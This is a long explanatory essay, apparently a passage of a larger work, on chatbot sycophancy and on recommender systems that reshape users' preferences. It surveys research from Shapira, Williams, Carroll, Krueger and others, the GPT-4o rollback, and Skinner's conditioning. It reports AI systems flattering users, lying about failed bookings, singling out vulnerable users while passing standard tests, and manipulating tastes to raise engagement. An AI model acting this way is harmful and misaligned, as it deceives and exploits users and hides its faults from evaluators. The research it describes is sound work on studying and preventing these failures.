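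Shapira and colleagues later tested several publicly available reward models. For each question containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 answers that went along with it and 64 that corrected it. The correcting answers received the higher average reward on most questions, but the agreeing answers did on roughly 30–40%. When the researchers had a chatbot generate many answers and keep the one with the highest reward, it became more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest, as their theory predicted.

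Who does the rating may matter a great deal. The misconception test used paid strangers with no stake in the belief, whereas a thumbs-up comes from the person who wrote the question. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that users' ratings produce rewards that favor sycophancy more, because a user who holds a mistaken belief will also find it convincing in an answer. They haven't tested this directly. In the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones, both in imagined situations and in live conversations. This fits the conjecture, but the comparison is only suggestive because the experiments also differed from the misconception test in subject matter.

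### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Users had approved of the new version in testing, but OpenAI had to withdraw it that month. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

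The update combined several changes involving memory, fresher data and user feedback. One added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but in OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

An invented example shows how this could happen without any single adjustment being large. Suppose the main reward is 0.5 higher for a frank answer than for a flattering one, and b is 0.1. A chatbot that starts out equally likely to give either answer will then flatter people less than 1% of the time. Adding a thumbs-up reward that is 0.41 higher for flattery raises this to 29%. If the other changes also halve the effect of the main reward, it rises to 83%.

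Before release, OpenAI's standard tests of the update's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in a comparison with the old version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' concerns and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

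The user trial relied on much the same kind of evidence as the new reward, including thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model that had become better at winning approval would do well on both, so the trial could hardly have shown whether the model had improved in other ways.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early use, including user feedback, that the model wasn't behaving as it should. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good.

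The episode is strong evidence that users can approve of a chatbot that has a serious fault. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the thumbs-up reward, because OpenAI made several changes at once and its posts don't measure how much each contributed.

### Training on simulated users

The GPT-4o update affected users generally, but Williams and colleagues had shown a few months earlier that harmful flattery could also develop when very few users reward it. They further trained a small Meta model, which had already received safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other language models.

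In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and approved when it encouraged them. The chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training. When only 2% of users approved of such encouragement, the chatbot still learned to recognise those users from details in their background and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In this condition, its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language were no different from the original model's.

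Attempts to prevent the problem had limited success. Mixing in ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. In the ticket-booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot began to talk users out of travelling instead.

All the users were simulated, and the vulnerable ones had traits that marked them as gullible or dependent, although the researchers report that the result didn't rely on those exact cues. The experiment shows that average approval and average test scores can both look fine while a chatbot treats a small group badly. This kind of targeting is harder when paid strangers rate the answers, because the chatbot normally has no information about the rater.

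### Agreement that ratings don't explain

Removing users' ratings from training wouldn't remove sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared 13 versions of small, publicly available models, from the original text predictors to the finished chatbots. They gave each model multiple-choice questions and suggested a wrong answer before the question or after the model had replied.

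The original text predictors already tended towards an answer that someone had suggested beforehand, and a professor's suggestion influenced them more than an unreliable stranger's. But they mostly kept their answers when a user simply objected afterwards. Every later version changed its answer more often after such objections. This tendency appeared once the models had learned to imitate example answers, before any training on preferences. Preference training then strengthened it in one family of models and weakened it in another.

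The finished and partly trained chatbots were far more likely to adopt a user's wrong answer when the user proposed it after they had answered. They then adopted it on 61–100% of the questions they would otherwise have got right, compared with 12–52% when the user proposed it before the question. The models in the main experiments were much smaller than the leading chatbots and weren't allowed to reason before answering, so the percentages may not apply to those chatbots. The results still suggest that imitation teaches chatbots some of the deference that critics attribute to ratings.

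### The argument from alignment myopia

Denton and colleagues see sycophancy as one symptom of a wider fault, which they call alignment myopia. They mean a narrow focus on people's immediate preferences, with too little attention to longer-term consequences. Their argument has five premises:

1. Developers train chatbots largely on judgements of single responses, made immediately.
2. Such training serves people well only if what they prefer in the moment is a reliable guide to what will benefit them over time.
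3. People use chatbots repeatedly, as tutors, colleagues and companions, so small effects accumulate.
4. Some behaviour pleases people at once but harms them when it is repeated.
5. Immediate ratings capture the pleasure and miss the later harm.

Training can therefore make harmful behaviour more common while every measurement improves. Denton and colleagues conclude that developers need evidence from longer periods. One proposed remedy is long-horizon training.

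The fifth premise is hard to dispute, since no rating of a message can reflect effects that haven't happened yet. The fourth depends on the case. Denton and colleagues cite research in which AI help impaired students' learning, and other research in which sycophantic answers made people less willing to repair a conflict. But they also cite evidence that carefully designed AI can support learning over time, and they acknowledge that long-term outcomes are hard to trace to a particular chatbot behaviour.

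The premises also don't establish the conclusion, because a rating that leaves out later harm doesn't by itself push training towards that harm. Shapira and colleagues' main theorem, which applies to any behaviour, implies that training makes a behaviour more common only when answers that show it tend to earn higher rewards. The argument therefore needs evidence, for each harm, that people give higher ratings to answers that cause it.

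Such evidence exists for sycophancy, but Denton and colleagues mostly infer the gradual loss of skills from the appeal of being spared effort. Their inference is plausible for someone who wants a report finished by five o'clock. However, a student revising for an exam might well rate a patient explanation higher than a completed answer.

### Written rules and penalties

If the first premise means that chatbots learn mainly from being liked, developers can reply that it is out of date. In May 2025 OpenAI said that its training rewards also reflected whether answers were correct, helpful, safe and consistent with its Model Spec, its published guidelines for how its models should behave. Denton and colleagues themselves discuss Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to follow written principles so that it depends less on people's ratings.

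They answer that written principles still generally apply to one response at a time. A rule against false flattery can rule out a dishonest reply, but a thousand replies might each satisfy it and together leave a person unable to decide anything alone. Having a rule also doesn't ensure that a chatbot follows it. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the sycophantic GPT-4o update. In reinforcement learning, a rule restrains a chatbot only to the extent that breaking it loses more reward than it gains.

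Shapira and colleagues work out how large that penalty would have to be. They subtract it whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief, and prove that it is the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the two-answer example, a penalty of 0.41 cancels the raters' preference for flattery and makes the two answers equally likely again. The method requires software that can detect when a user is mistaken and when an answer agrees with them. Agreement is often implicit, and a chatbot trained against a faulty detector may learn to exploit its errors. The penalty also does not remove sycophancy that was present before preference training.

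### Users who want disagreement

Many people don't want a flatterer. In an experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 participants had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose which one they would most like to keep talking to. Of these participants, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot and 45.4% chose one of the other two. Those who chose the sycophantic one were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the rest to say that it gave the most useful advice.

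*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users were similarly divided. Some complained that it never pushed back, and that praise became meaningless once they realised it would validate any position. Others valued the validation. One user discussed an article about a woman going through a divorce who found ChatGPT helpful even though it only flattered her.

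These differences weaken the claim that approval must lead to flattery, because a user who wants criticism can reward it. But a chatbot trained on everyone's pooled ratings can still give all users what a slim majority prefers. Letting each person choose a style would help, and after withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would offer several default personalities.

Choosing a blunt personality is also a stated preference, but users make that choice before any answer has pleased or upset them, so it may be closer to what they would endorse on reflection. However, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* warns that what people say they want from AI may not match what they prefer in actual conversations. The man with the video app could ask for a candid adviser, then press thumbs-down a few days later when it takes his sister's side. A company that records both the request and the rating still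 has to decide which to train on.

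## Preferences that the system itself changes

The man who asked for a candid adviser and then rated it poorly gave the company two conflicting preferences to choose between. Suppose instead that months of agreeable answers gave him a new taste for agreement. To satisfy his preferences, the company would have to decide whether to serve those he had before using the product or those he developed by using it.

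*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells an AI assistant to refuse any later request she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. It is already unclear which instruction the assistant should follow. Suppose developers had also trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health achieved this better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up eating badly and feeling content, an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

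### A model in which tastes can change

Researchers usually describe a system that makes a series of decisions as a Markov decision process. The process has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores every step. A policy is a way of choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. The reward function stays the same throughout.

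Carroll and colleagues' Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process adds a description of the person, written θ, which covers anything in their mind that affects how they judge an outcome: tastes, beliefs, moods. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. Actions can now alter the person as well as the world, so the transition rule gives the probability of both together:

T(next state, next θ | state, θ, action)

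The same action can therefore score well by one reward function and badly by another. If no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have, the problem is "normatively ambiguous", meaning that the facts alone don't determine what the system should do. For example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Each exposure is worth −100 by his original preferences, but 100 once he has become a conspiracy theorist. He would then want the system to continue even if he later stopped believing.

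Mathematically, we can treat θ as another part of the state and let a single reward function take it into account. This does not remove the ambiguity, because whoever writes that function still decides which version of Bob counts.

People's choices can change without their tastes changing. Someone who turns down breakfast because they have already eaten is full, and someone who stops buying a supplement on learning that it doesn't work has changed a belief. Carroll and colleagues would prefer to keep such cases separate, but current methods for learning people's preferences can't reliably do so. A measured preference shift may therefore be partly a change in mood or information.

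### Ten days with two feeds

Suppose a company can offer the man with the video app one of two feeds for ten days. Feed A shows a mix of things he already likes. It doesn't change his tastes and is worth 6 a day to him. Feed B shows strangers shouting at each other. It is worth only 3 on the first day, but watching it that day gives him a taste for it. Each later day is worth 10 by his new tastes and 2 by his old ones.

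| | Day 1 | Each later day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed A | 6 | 6 | 60 |
| Feed B, by his tastes at the time | 3 | 10 | 93 |
| Feed B, by his original tastes | 3 | 2 | 21 |

B scores 93 to A's 60 by his tastes at the time, but only 21 to A's 60 by his original tastes. Both comparisons use accurate information about what he likes, so better surveys wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

An optimiser that looks only one day ahead picks A, because 6 is more than 3. If it looks two days ahead, it picks B, by 13 to 12. But if B's first day were worth 7, even the one-day optimiser would pick B, although B would then be worth only 25 over the ten days by his original tastes.

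Suppose feed B is guitar lessons instead, with every number the same. The first day gives him sore fingers and is worth 3. Then he starts to hear what he is doing and comes to love it, though by his original tastes an evening of scales would still be worth only 2. This change would probably take longer than ten days, but the sums work equally well with months. A system that judges by his original tastes rejects the lessons by 60 to 21, just as it rejected the shouting, so the rule that protected him before now keeps him from growing.

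Carroll and colleagues retell their Bob example with a different story but the same mathematical structure, and influence that looked sinister in the first version can look desirable in the second. They conclude that the structure alone may not be enough to identify the right objective. Telling desirable influence from sinister influence requires something outside the model, such as a judgement about what the new preference is worth or how the person acquired it.

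### Eight ways to judge a changing person

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what it would mean to serve someone whose tastes change. Applying them all to the two feeds requires a few more invented numbers. By the man's new tastes, a day of feed A is worth 4 and feed B's first day is worth 10. The example also assumes that his tastes would have stayed the same without any feed.

| Notion | Tastes that judge each day | Choice |
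|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he has that day | B, 93 to 60 |
| Final reward | Those he ends up with | B, 100 to 60 |
| Initial reward | Those he started with | A, 60 to 21 |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had without the system | A, 60 to 21 |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those he has that day, provided the system doesn't alter how they develop | A, since B breaks the condition |
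| Myopic reward | Today's, with no regard for later days | A, 6 to 3 |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has picked as correct | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set he could come to have | A or nothing |

Real-time and final reward both give the system an incentive to change people. A recommender trained to maximise engagement over time comes closest to real-time reward, since each click reflects the user's tastes at that moment. In Bob's case, the first exposure scores −100 and every later one scores +100, so real-time reward favours converting him whenever the plan covers three or more steps. Final reward permits conversion even more readily, because it scores every step, including the conversion itself, by the converted Bob's preferences. Carroll and colleagues suggest that training a chatbot on ratings resembles final reward, because raters judge an answer after it may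 already have persuaded or flattered them. They acknowledge that these comparisons rest on simplifications.

Three of the notions use tastes that the system hasn't altered. One of these, initial reward, can lock people into their earlier tastes. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his tastes, and later begins to doubt, the policy that best satisfies his initial tastes is to draw him back into conspiracy theories. A therapy chatbot trained on a user's current preferences might likewise keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that the user was about to question. Retraining may not help, because a person who is locked in will ask for more of the same.

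A system that maximizes initial reward can also push people away from the tastes they started with. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His AI assistant can motivate him to become one, but he will hate it once he does. The assistant should still encourage him if it is judged by his initial tastes, and it should keep doing so while he is miserable.

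Natural shifts reward allows for the changes a person would have gone through anyway, so it avoids some of this lock-in. But it doesn't reward the system for improving on those changes, so it gives the system no reason to help a man who would never have taken up the guitar by himself. The constrained version forbids the system from altering the course of his tastes at all. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the system can meet this condition only by doing nothing.

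Privileged reward works well if someone picks the right set of tastes, such as those the person would have if they knew more and thought more clearly. This standard is close to reflective preference and has the same difficulty, which is that somebody has to say what those tastes are. Even a good choice wouldn't remove the poet's problem, since the best way to satisfy the chosen tastes may be to give the person different ones.

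ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, permits some influence on preferences. A policy passes only if it scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it can't improve under one reward function without making it worse under another. Suppose evenings without a feed are worth 3 each by either set of tastes, or 30 in all. Feed A is worth 60 by the old tastes and 40 by the new, so it passes. Feed B is worth 21 by the old tastes, so it fails, and so do the guitar lessons. If evenings without a feed are worth 5 each, feed A fails too, because by the new tastes it is worth 40 and having no feed is worth 50. The system should then do nothing.

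Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight notions either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their small examples show that a notion can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail in ordinary use or rule out a better one. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people help friends and relatives whose tastes change without working out a theory of which of their tastes count.

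### Why short horizons help only in part

One possible remedy is to stop the system from planning ahead. A system that optimizes only for today has no incentive to change what someone will want tomorrow. Carroll and colleagues identify two ways in which this helps. Some kinds of influence take many steps, and a system trained on shorter plans never tries them. Others are possible but don't produce a net gain in time, as with feed B when its first day is worth 3.

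They prove a general version of the second point for cases with two possible sets of tastes and an irreversible switch that the system can trigger. Suppose the best long-run average reward after the switch is higher than any the system could get without it. Then, if each day's reward is judged by the tastes the person has that day, the switch is always worthwhile for a system that plans far enough ahead. In the feed example, the average is 10 after the switch and 6 without it. Even if the first day of feed B were worth −1,000, a system planning 253 days ahead would choose it.

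But a shorter horizon also leaves out long-term harms. Clickbait gets a click today but makes users trust the recommendations less afterwards. A system that optimizes only for the next click will serve it every time, while one that plans further ahead has an incentive to stop. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, according to a 2019 talk that Carroll and colleagues cite. The right horizon therefore depends on whether the harm eventually lowers the reward, as lost trust does by reducing clicks. A new taste for shouting increases clicks, so it never lowers the reward.

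### Simulations of recommenders that change tastes

These arguments grew out of earlier work in which researchers tested recommenders on simulated users. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) began by observing that a system can predict clicks more accurately either by modelling its users better or by changing them so that they are easier to predict.

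Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service in which seeing an article on a topic always increased a user's interest in that topic, and users drifted away if the top article didn't interest them. The recommender was trained only to predict the next click, so its training should not have rewarded changing users' interests to get later clicks. The researchers then added population-based training, a common way of tuning models. They ran 20 copies of the recommender side by side and, every ten steps, replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Because this selects for results that build up over several steps, it can favour copies whose users have become predictable, even though no copy plans ahead.

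The extra stage made predictions more accurate and made users' interests change faster and further. The additional change appeared only with recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Rotating the copies among users, so that none would benefit from its own earlier influence, solved the problem in simpler tests but not in the news service. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the drift into their simulated users. They showed that an apparently harmless change to the training method can increase that drift, which is another reason not to rely on a short horizon.

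Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied recommenders that plan ahead. They say a recommender exploits "user tampering" if it would have learned to recommend something different had its recommendations been unable to affect users' later preferences. In their simulation, a recommender made 30 political recommendations to each user, choosing each time between left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on each of the other two kinds. Showing partisan users articles from the opposite side made them more partisan, raising their chance of clicking on articles from their own side to a maximum of 75%.

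The recommender learned a three-phase strategy. For a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what the user liked. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, which the user seldom clicked on but which strengthened their left-wing tastes. Then it recommended left-wing articles until the end. It did the reverse for right-wing users, and it gave the centrist, whose tastes it couldn't shift, what the centrist already liked.

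Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude alternative that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. It earned similar rewards. They find this alarming because training kept producing the manipulative strategy even though a gentler one would have done about as well. The result also gives some reason for hope, since a company might lose little by banning the manipulative strategy. The simulation can't be used to estimate the size of either effect on a real platform. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe their model of polarisation as greatly simplified, and it represented each user's tastes with three numbers.

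Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to measure and prevent such shifts. Their simulated users gradually adopted whatever tastes they expected the recommender to serve best. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably than others, which made them more profitable to serve. The researchers scored the items users picked against three sets of tastes: the users' tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations, which served as a stand-in for natural change.

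| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans for the long term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans for the long term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The pattern resembles the ten-day example. The recommender that planned ahead raised engagement from 5.71 to 7.49, but its value to users, judged by their original tastes, was slightly negative. It drove almost everyone's tastes to the same place. The one-step recommender moved tastes in the same direction, though less far.

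The penalised version had to do well on all three measures, and it kept users much closer to where they had started. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight. Engagement was about 30% lower than with the unpenalised long-term planner, which a company would hardly consider slight, but only about 8% lower than with the recommender that looked one step ahead.

A company can't observe its users' original tastes directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from records of what users saw and chose. The model ranked the recommenders in the right order, but it overestimated the harmful one's combined score, giving 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. An audit that relied on such a model might identify the worse of two systems and still underestimate how bad it was.

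All three simulations show what can happen if recommendations change tastes in the way the researchers assumed. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which a long-term planner would act on its incentives, and that real settings may differ. They also wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice.

### Evidence from real users

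Experiments show that real platforms affect their users. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changes to the feed altered the emotions people expressed in their own posts. They also cite a randomised study from before the 2018 American elections, in which people who gave up Facebook followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Other research they describe found that recommenders make what people consume more alike over time without increasing overall satisfaction.

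None of these results isolates the effect shown in the simulations, where a ranking gives people new tastes because those tastes are easier to serve. An emotion expressed in a post may pass within hours, so it may not reflect a change in taste. Giving up Facebook removes friends, news, adverts and arguments along with the ranking, so we can't tell from the study which of them had been polarising people. People who watch increasingly similar videos may have changed their tastes, or they may be choosing from what the recommender offers.

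The effects look smaller in direct studies of a ranking than in the simulations. In the audit of Twitter's feed, ranked tweets made readers feel only slightly worse about their political opponents. Participants reported how each tweet made them feel, so the result doesn't show a lasting change. It doesn't rule out a larger one either, because small effects could add up over years of use, though they could also fade as people get used to the feed.

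Recent studies of changing tastes don't all match what the simulations suggest. In the month-long British chatbot trial of 2025, the relationship-seeking versions lost most of their early lead in appeal, even as people grew sadder about conversations ending. In the 2026 experiment on designing Bluesky feeds, the chatbot interview seems to have made people harder to please, whereas the theoretical worry is that systems will make them easier to please.

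Neither experiment involved a system that had learned over months to shape its users for profit. A more direct test would randomly assign people to different rankings for most of a year, then let them all choose freely from the same material and compare what they picked. It would also need to distinguish new tastes from habit, since a person may keep opening an app without liking it any more than before.

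### Constructive alignment and who chooses the direction

Kanwal and Tran propose "constructive alignment", which means governing how a system influences people's preferences over time instead of trying to satisfy a fixed set. On their account, preferences come in layers, from passing wants to practical goals, identity and lasting values. They change throughout life, and people form them partly by interacting with tools, institutions and one another, so any system that people use heavily will help form them. Kanwal and Tran therefore argue that researchers should stop treating this influence as a side effect to eliminate.

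Their model builds on the one from 2024. It treats the person's beliefs separately from their preferences, and it separates what the AI does from how designers present it, so that one can ask whether autoplay or the choice of video caused a change. The system tries to increase the person's well-being, which it can only estimate, within five constraints:

- Inner coherence: it should not set people's momentary wants against their goals and values.
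- Reflective endorsement: people should approve, looking back, of how things went.
- Bounded influence: it should not move their preferences too far or too fast.
- Epistemic integrity: it should not make their factual beliefs less accurate.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure it is of what they want, the more it should keep their options open.

Several constraints together can rule out changes that one alone would allow. Reflective endorsement uses the person's preferences at the end of the period, so it has the same weakness as final reward, since the converted Bob endorses his conversion. Epistemic integrity would rule out the conversion because Bob now believes things that are false. But it wouldn't rule out a taste for videos of people shouting, which needn't involve any false belief. Inner coherence might, if the man still values the time he meant to spend on the guitar. If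 the feed has changed his values as well, only bounded influence could rule out the change.

Bounded influence compares a person's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline, such as not using the system. One limit caps the distance between the two on any given day, and another caps the sum of the daily distances. As written, the first limits how far preferences can ever move from the baseline, however slowly they move. Kanwal and Tran present it as a limit on speed, but that would require measuring the change from one day to the next. The second limit restricts lasting changes the most. If the distance between the man's old and new tastes is 1, a craze that lasts two days adds 2 to the sum, while a love of the guitar that begins on day two and continues adds 9 by day ten.

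How much of the allowance a system uses therefore depends largely on the baseline. For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the system with a human tutor rather than with leaving the student alone. The guitar lessons would then use little of the allowance, because a good teacher would also have changed the man's tastes. They also concede that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when a person's existing path involves addiction, violence or discrimination, since steering the person off that path may preserve their agency.

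Each of these adjustments is reasonable, but each requires somebody to decide beforehand how a person ought to change. Choosing a tutor as the baseline assumes that learning is good, and choosing recovery assumes that giving up drugs is good. Few people would dispute the second assumption, but a company could as easily argue that its heaviest users have discovered a new enthusiasm. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their framework can't settle which changes are improvements without further value judgements, and they leave the baseline and the size of each limit to whoever applies it. They criticise ParetoUD for being so cautious that it would often recommend doing nothing, but their own approach avoids this by allowing judgements that ParetoUD was designed to avoid.

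The company could avoid making those judgements itself by asking people which changes they want. The man may be unable to say how much he will enjoy playing the guitar, but he can say that he would like to become someone who enjoys it, and that he wouldn't like to become someone who enjoys watching strangers fight. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model to include such preferences about one's own preferences, which it can't yet express directly. This would distinguish the guitar lessons from the videos of fights when the numbers alone aren't enough to do so. But it would also let the man decide based on what he wants now, and he may be wrong about what is worth wanting. Last year's feed may also have influenced his answer already.

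## Reinforcement and the comparison with behavioural conditioning

The man with the video app may open it at ten every night without valuing it any more than he did last year. Rewards can build habits like this, and psychologists spent decades studying how this happens in rats and pigeons. Critics of social media often compare its users to those animals, and some app designers have made the same comparison approvingly. Both groups draw on the work of B. F. Skinner, an American psychologist who thought his findings also showed how to organise a society.

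### Skinner's experiments

As a behaviourist, Skinner wanted psychology to explain behaviour without referring to minds or intentions. Ivan Pavlov had earlier sounded a metronome whenever he gave a dog food, until the sound alone made the dog salivate. Pavlov's dog got its food whatever it did, whereas Skinner studied animals whose own behaviour brought the food. In *The Behavior of Organisms* (1938) he described putting a hungry rat in a closed chamber with a lever that released food pellets. The rat pressed the lever by chance at first, then more and more often. This is operant conditioning, which changes how often a behaviour occurs by controlling what follows it. The B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Reflections on Behaviorism and Society* quotes his summary: "Behavior could be changed by changing its consequences".

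A reward can strengthen only what an animal already does. Skinner addressed this limit with shaping, which means rewarding closer and closer approximations to the behaviour the trainer wants. First Things' *B. F. Skinner Is Back* describes how his team taught a pigeon to bowl during the Second World War, in a Minneapolis flour mill where they were training birds to guide missiles. They rewarded the pigeon for moving near a small wooden ball, then for touching it. Within minutes it was knocking the ball off the walls.

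If the food stops coming, the animal presses less and eventually almost gives up. Skinner called this extinction. How long it takes depends on how often the animal's presses used to pay off. Charles Ferster and Skinner catalogued the possible arrangements in *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957), and four of them are basic:

| Schedule | Which response earns food | Usual pattern of responding |
|---|---|---|
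| Fixed ratio | Every tenth, say | Fast, with a pause after each reward |
| Variable ratio | Every tenth on average, unpredictably | Fast and steady |
| Fixed interval | The first one after a set time | Slow after a reward, faster as the next falls due |
| Variable interval | The first one after an unpredictable time | Steady and moderate |

An animal that presses twice as fast on a ratio schedule gets food twice as fast, but extra presses on an interval schedule bring almost no extra food. Variable-ratio schedules also remove the reason to pause, because the next press might bring food.

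Variable-ratio schedules also make extinction slow, meaning that the behaviour takes a long time to fade after the rewards stop. Suppose each press has a one-in-ten chance of producing food. The chance of 20 presses in a row producing none is 12% (0.9 to the power of 20), so such a run doesn't show that anything has changed. The chance falls below 1% only at 44 presses. An animal that has always got food on every press can notice the change after one unrewarded press. Slot machines pay out on something close to a variable-ratio schedule, which is why people so often compare apps to slot machines.

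### Skinner's plan for society

Skinner's novel *Walden Two* (1948) describes a community whose planners satisfy members' preferences by choosing what those preferences will be. They arrange rewards so that members want to do what the community needs. When a visiting philosopher accuses the founder of despotism, the founder replies that the members do as they like, and the planners merely see to it that they like the right things.

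Skinner gave the argument without the story in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971). It runs roughly as follows:

1. What people do depends on their genes and on the consequences their behaviour has had, so there is no inner self that chooses independently of both.
2. Parents, schools, employers and markets all supply such consequences, so they already control behaviour.
3. Declining to design these consequences frees nobody. It leaves control to accident, or to people with worse aims.
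4. We should therefore design them deliberately, using rewards in preference to punishments.

Skinner added that the tradition of defending freedom had taught people to resist threats, but not control that feels pleasant. Many critics of feeds would agree. A company could use his third step in its own defence, since a chronological feed also rewards some habits and not others. But even if everything influences us, some influences may respect a person's autonomy better than others. Skinner's second step applies equally to both kinds, such as a good argument and a slot machine.

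The linguist Noam Chomsky attacked the theory behind the plan. In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), Skinner had extended operant conditioning to language, with other people's approval replacing food as the reward. In his 1959 review, as First Things recounts it, Chomsky objected that "stimulus" and "response" become hopelessly vague outside the laboratory. Children also produce and recognise sentences that nobody has ever rewarded, and people talk about things that aren't there to stimulate them. In The New York Review of Books in 1971, Chomsky called Skinner's science so empty that it suited a libertarian as well as a fascist.

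Chomsky's objection matters for feeds. If a reinforcer is whatever makes a behaviour more frequent, then saying that a man watches clips because they reinforce watching only repeats that he watches them. To avoid this circularity, a researcher has to identify the reward beforehand, such as the number of likes on a post, and predict its effect. Chomsky's criticism applies to extending the results of rat experiments to human life, not to the experiments themselves. According to First Things, Skinner himself warned in 1938 that his results didn't justify extrapolating to people.

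The Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions held a symposium on the proposal in Santa Barbara, and Wheeler (1973) collected the papers in *Beyond the Punitive Society*. John Platt wrote of a "Skinnerian revolution", but the philosopher Chaim Perelman called behaviourism an enlightened despotism. His phrase implies that the planners may mean well but hold a great deal of power. Skinner's remedy in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* was countercontrol, meaning that the people being controlled should be able to affect what happens to their controllers. App users have some countercontrol because they can leave, though the students who stayed on TikTok only because their friends did had less of it than the company's records would suggest.

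### Testing the comparison with feeds

The comparison treats a swipe or a refresh as the response, and an unpredictable good clip or a burst of likes as the reward. It treats as shaping the use of A/B tests, in which a company shows different designs to different groups of users and keeps the one that does best.

The best-known critical version of the comparison is Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), which presents Skinner as a forerunner of companies that profit from predicting and modifying behaviour. Earlier, B. J. Fogg's *Persuasive Technology* (2003) had listed conditioning among the ways a product can influence people, and Nir Eyal's *Hooked* (2014) had recommended variable rewards for building habit-forming products. These books show that some designers wanted to use conditioning, but they are poor evidence that it works as advertised, since a critic and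 a consultant both have reasons to make the technique sound powerful.

Different parts of an app follow different reinforcement schedules. Swiping through videos is like a variable-ratio schedule, because any swipe may bring up a good one. Checking for a friend's reply is closer to a variable-interval schedule, because the reply arrives when the friend writes it, however often the user checks. A ranking algorithm works against the slot-machine effect in one respect, because if it predicted users' preferences perfectly, every video would be a good one and the reward would no longer be unpredictable.

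Skinner's rats were hungry and confined with a lever and little else to do, whereas a person using social media at home has usually eaten and could play the guitar or phone a friend instead. The difference is large, but it is one of degree, because someone who gets little attention from other people may be short of the attention that likes supply. *The Reinforcement Effect of Social Media Likes in Depression*, a study of Twitter users, raises this possibility for people with depression.

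Unlike rats, people can also foresee what an app will do to their evening and delete it. An experiment on screen time has tested how well people use this ability.

Much of what a feed delivers is useful as well as pleasant. A walker who refreshes a weather forecast six times before setting out wants to know whether it will rain, and she stops checking when she has her answer. Her behaviour is a little like that of a pigeon pecking a button in a conditioning experiment, and a simple count of refreshes would not distinguish her from someone who can't stop.

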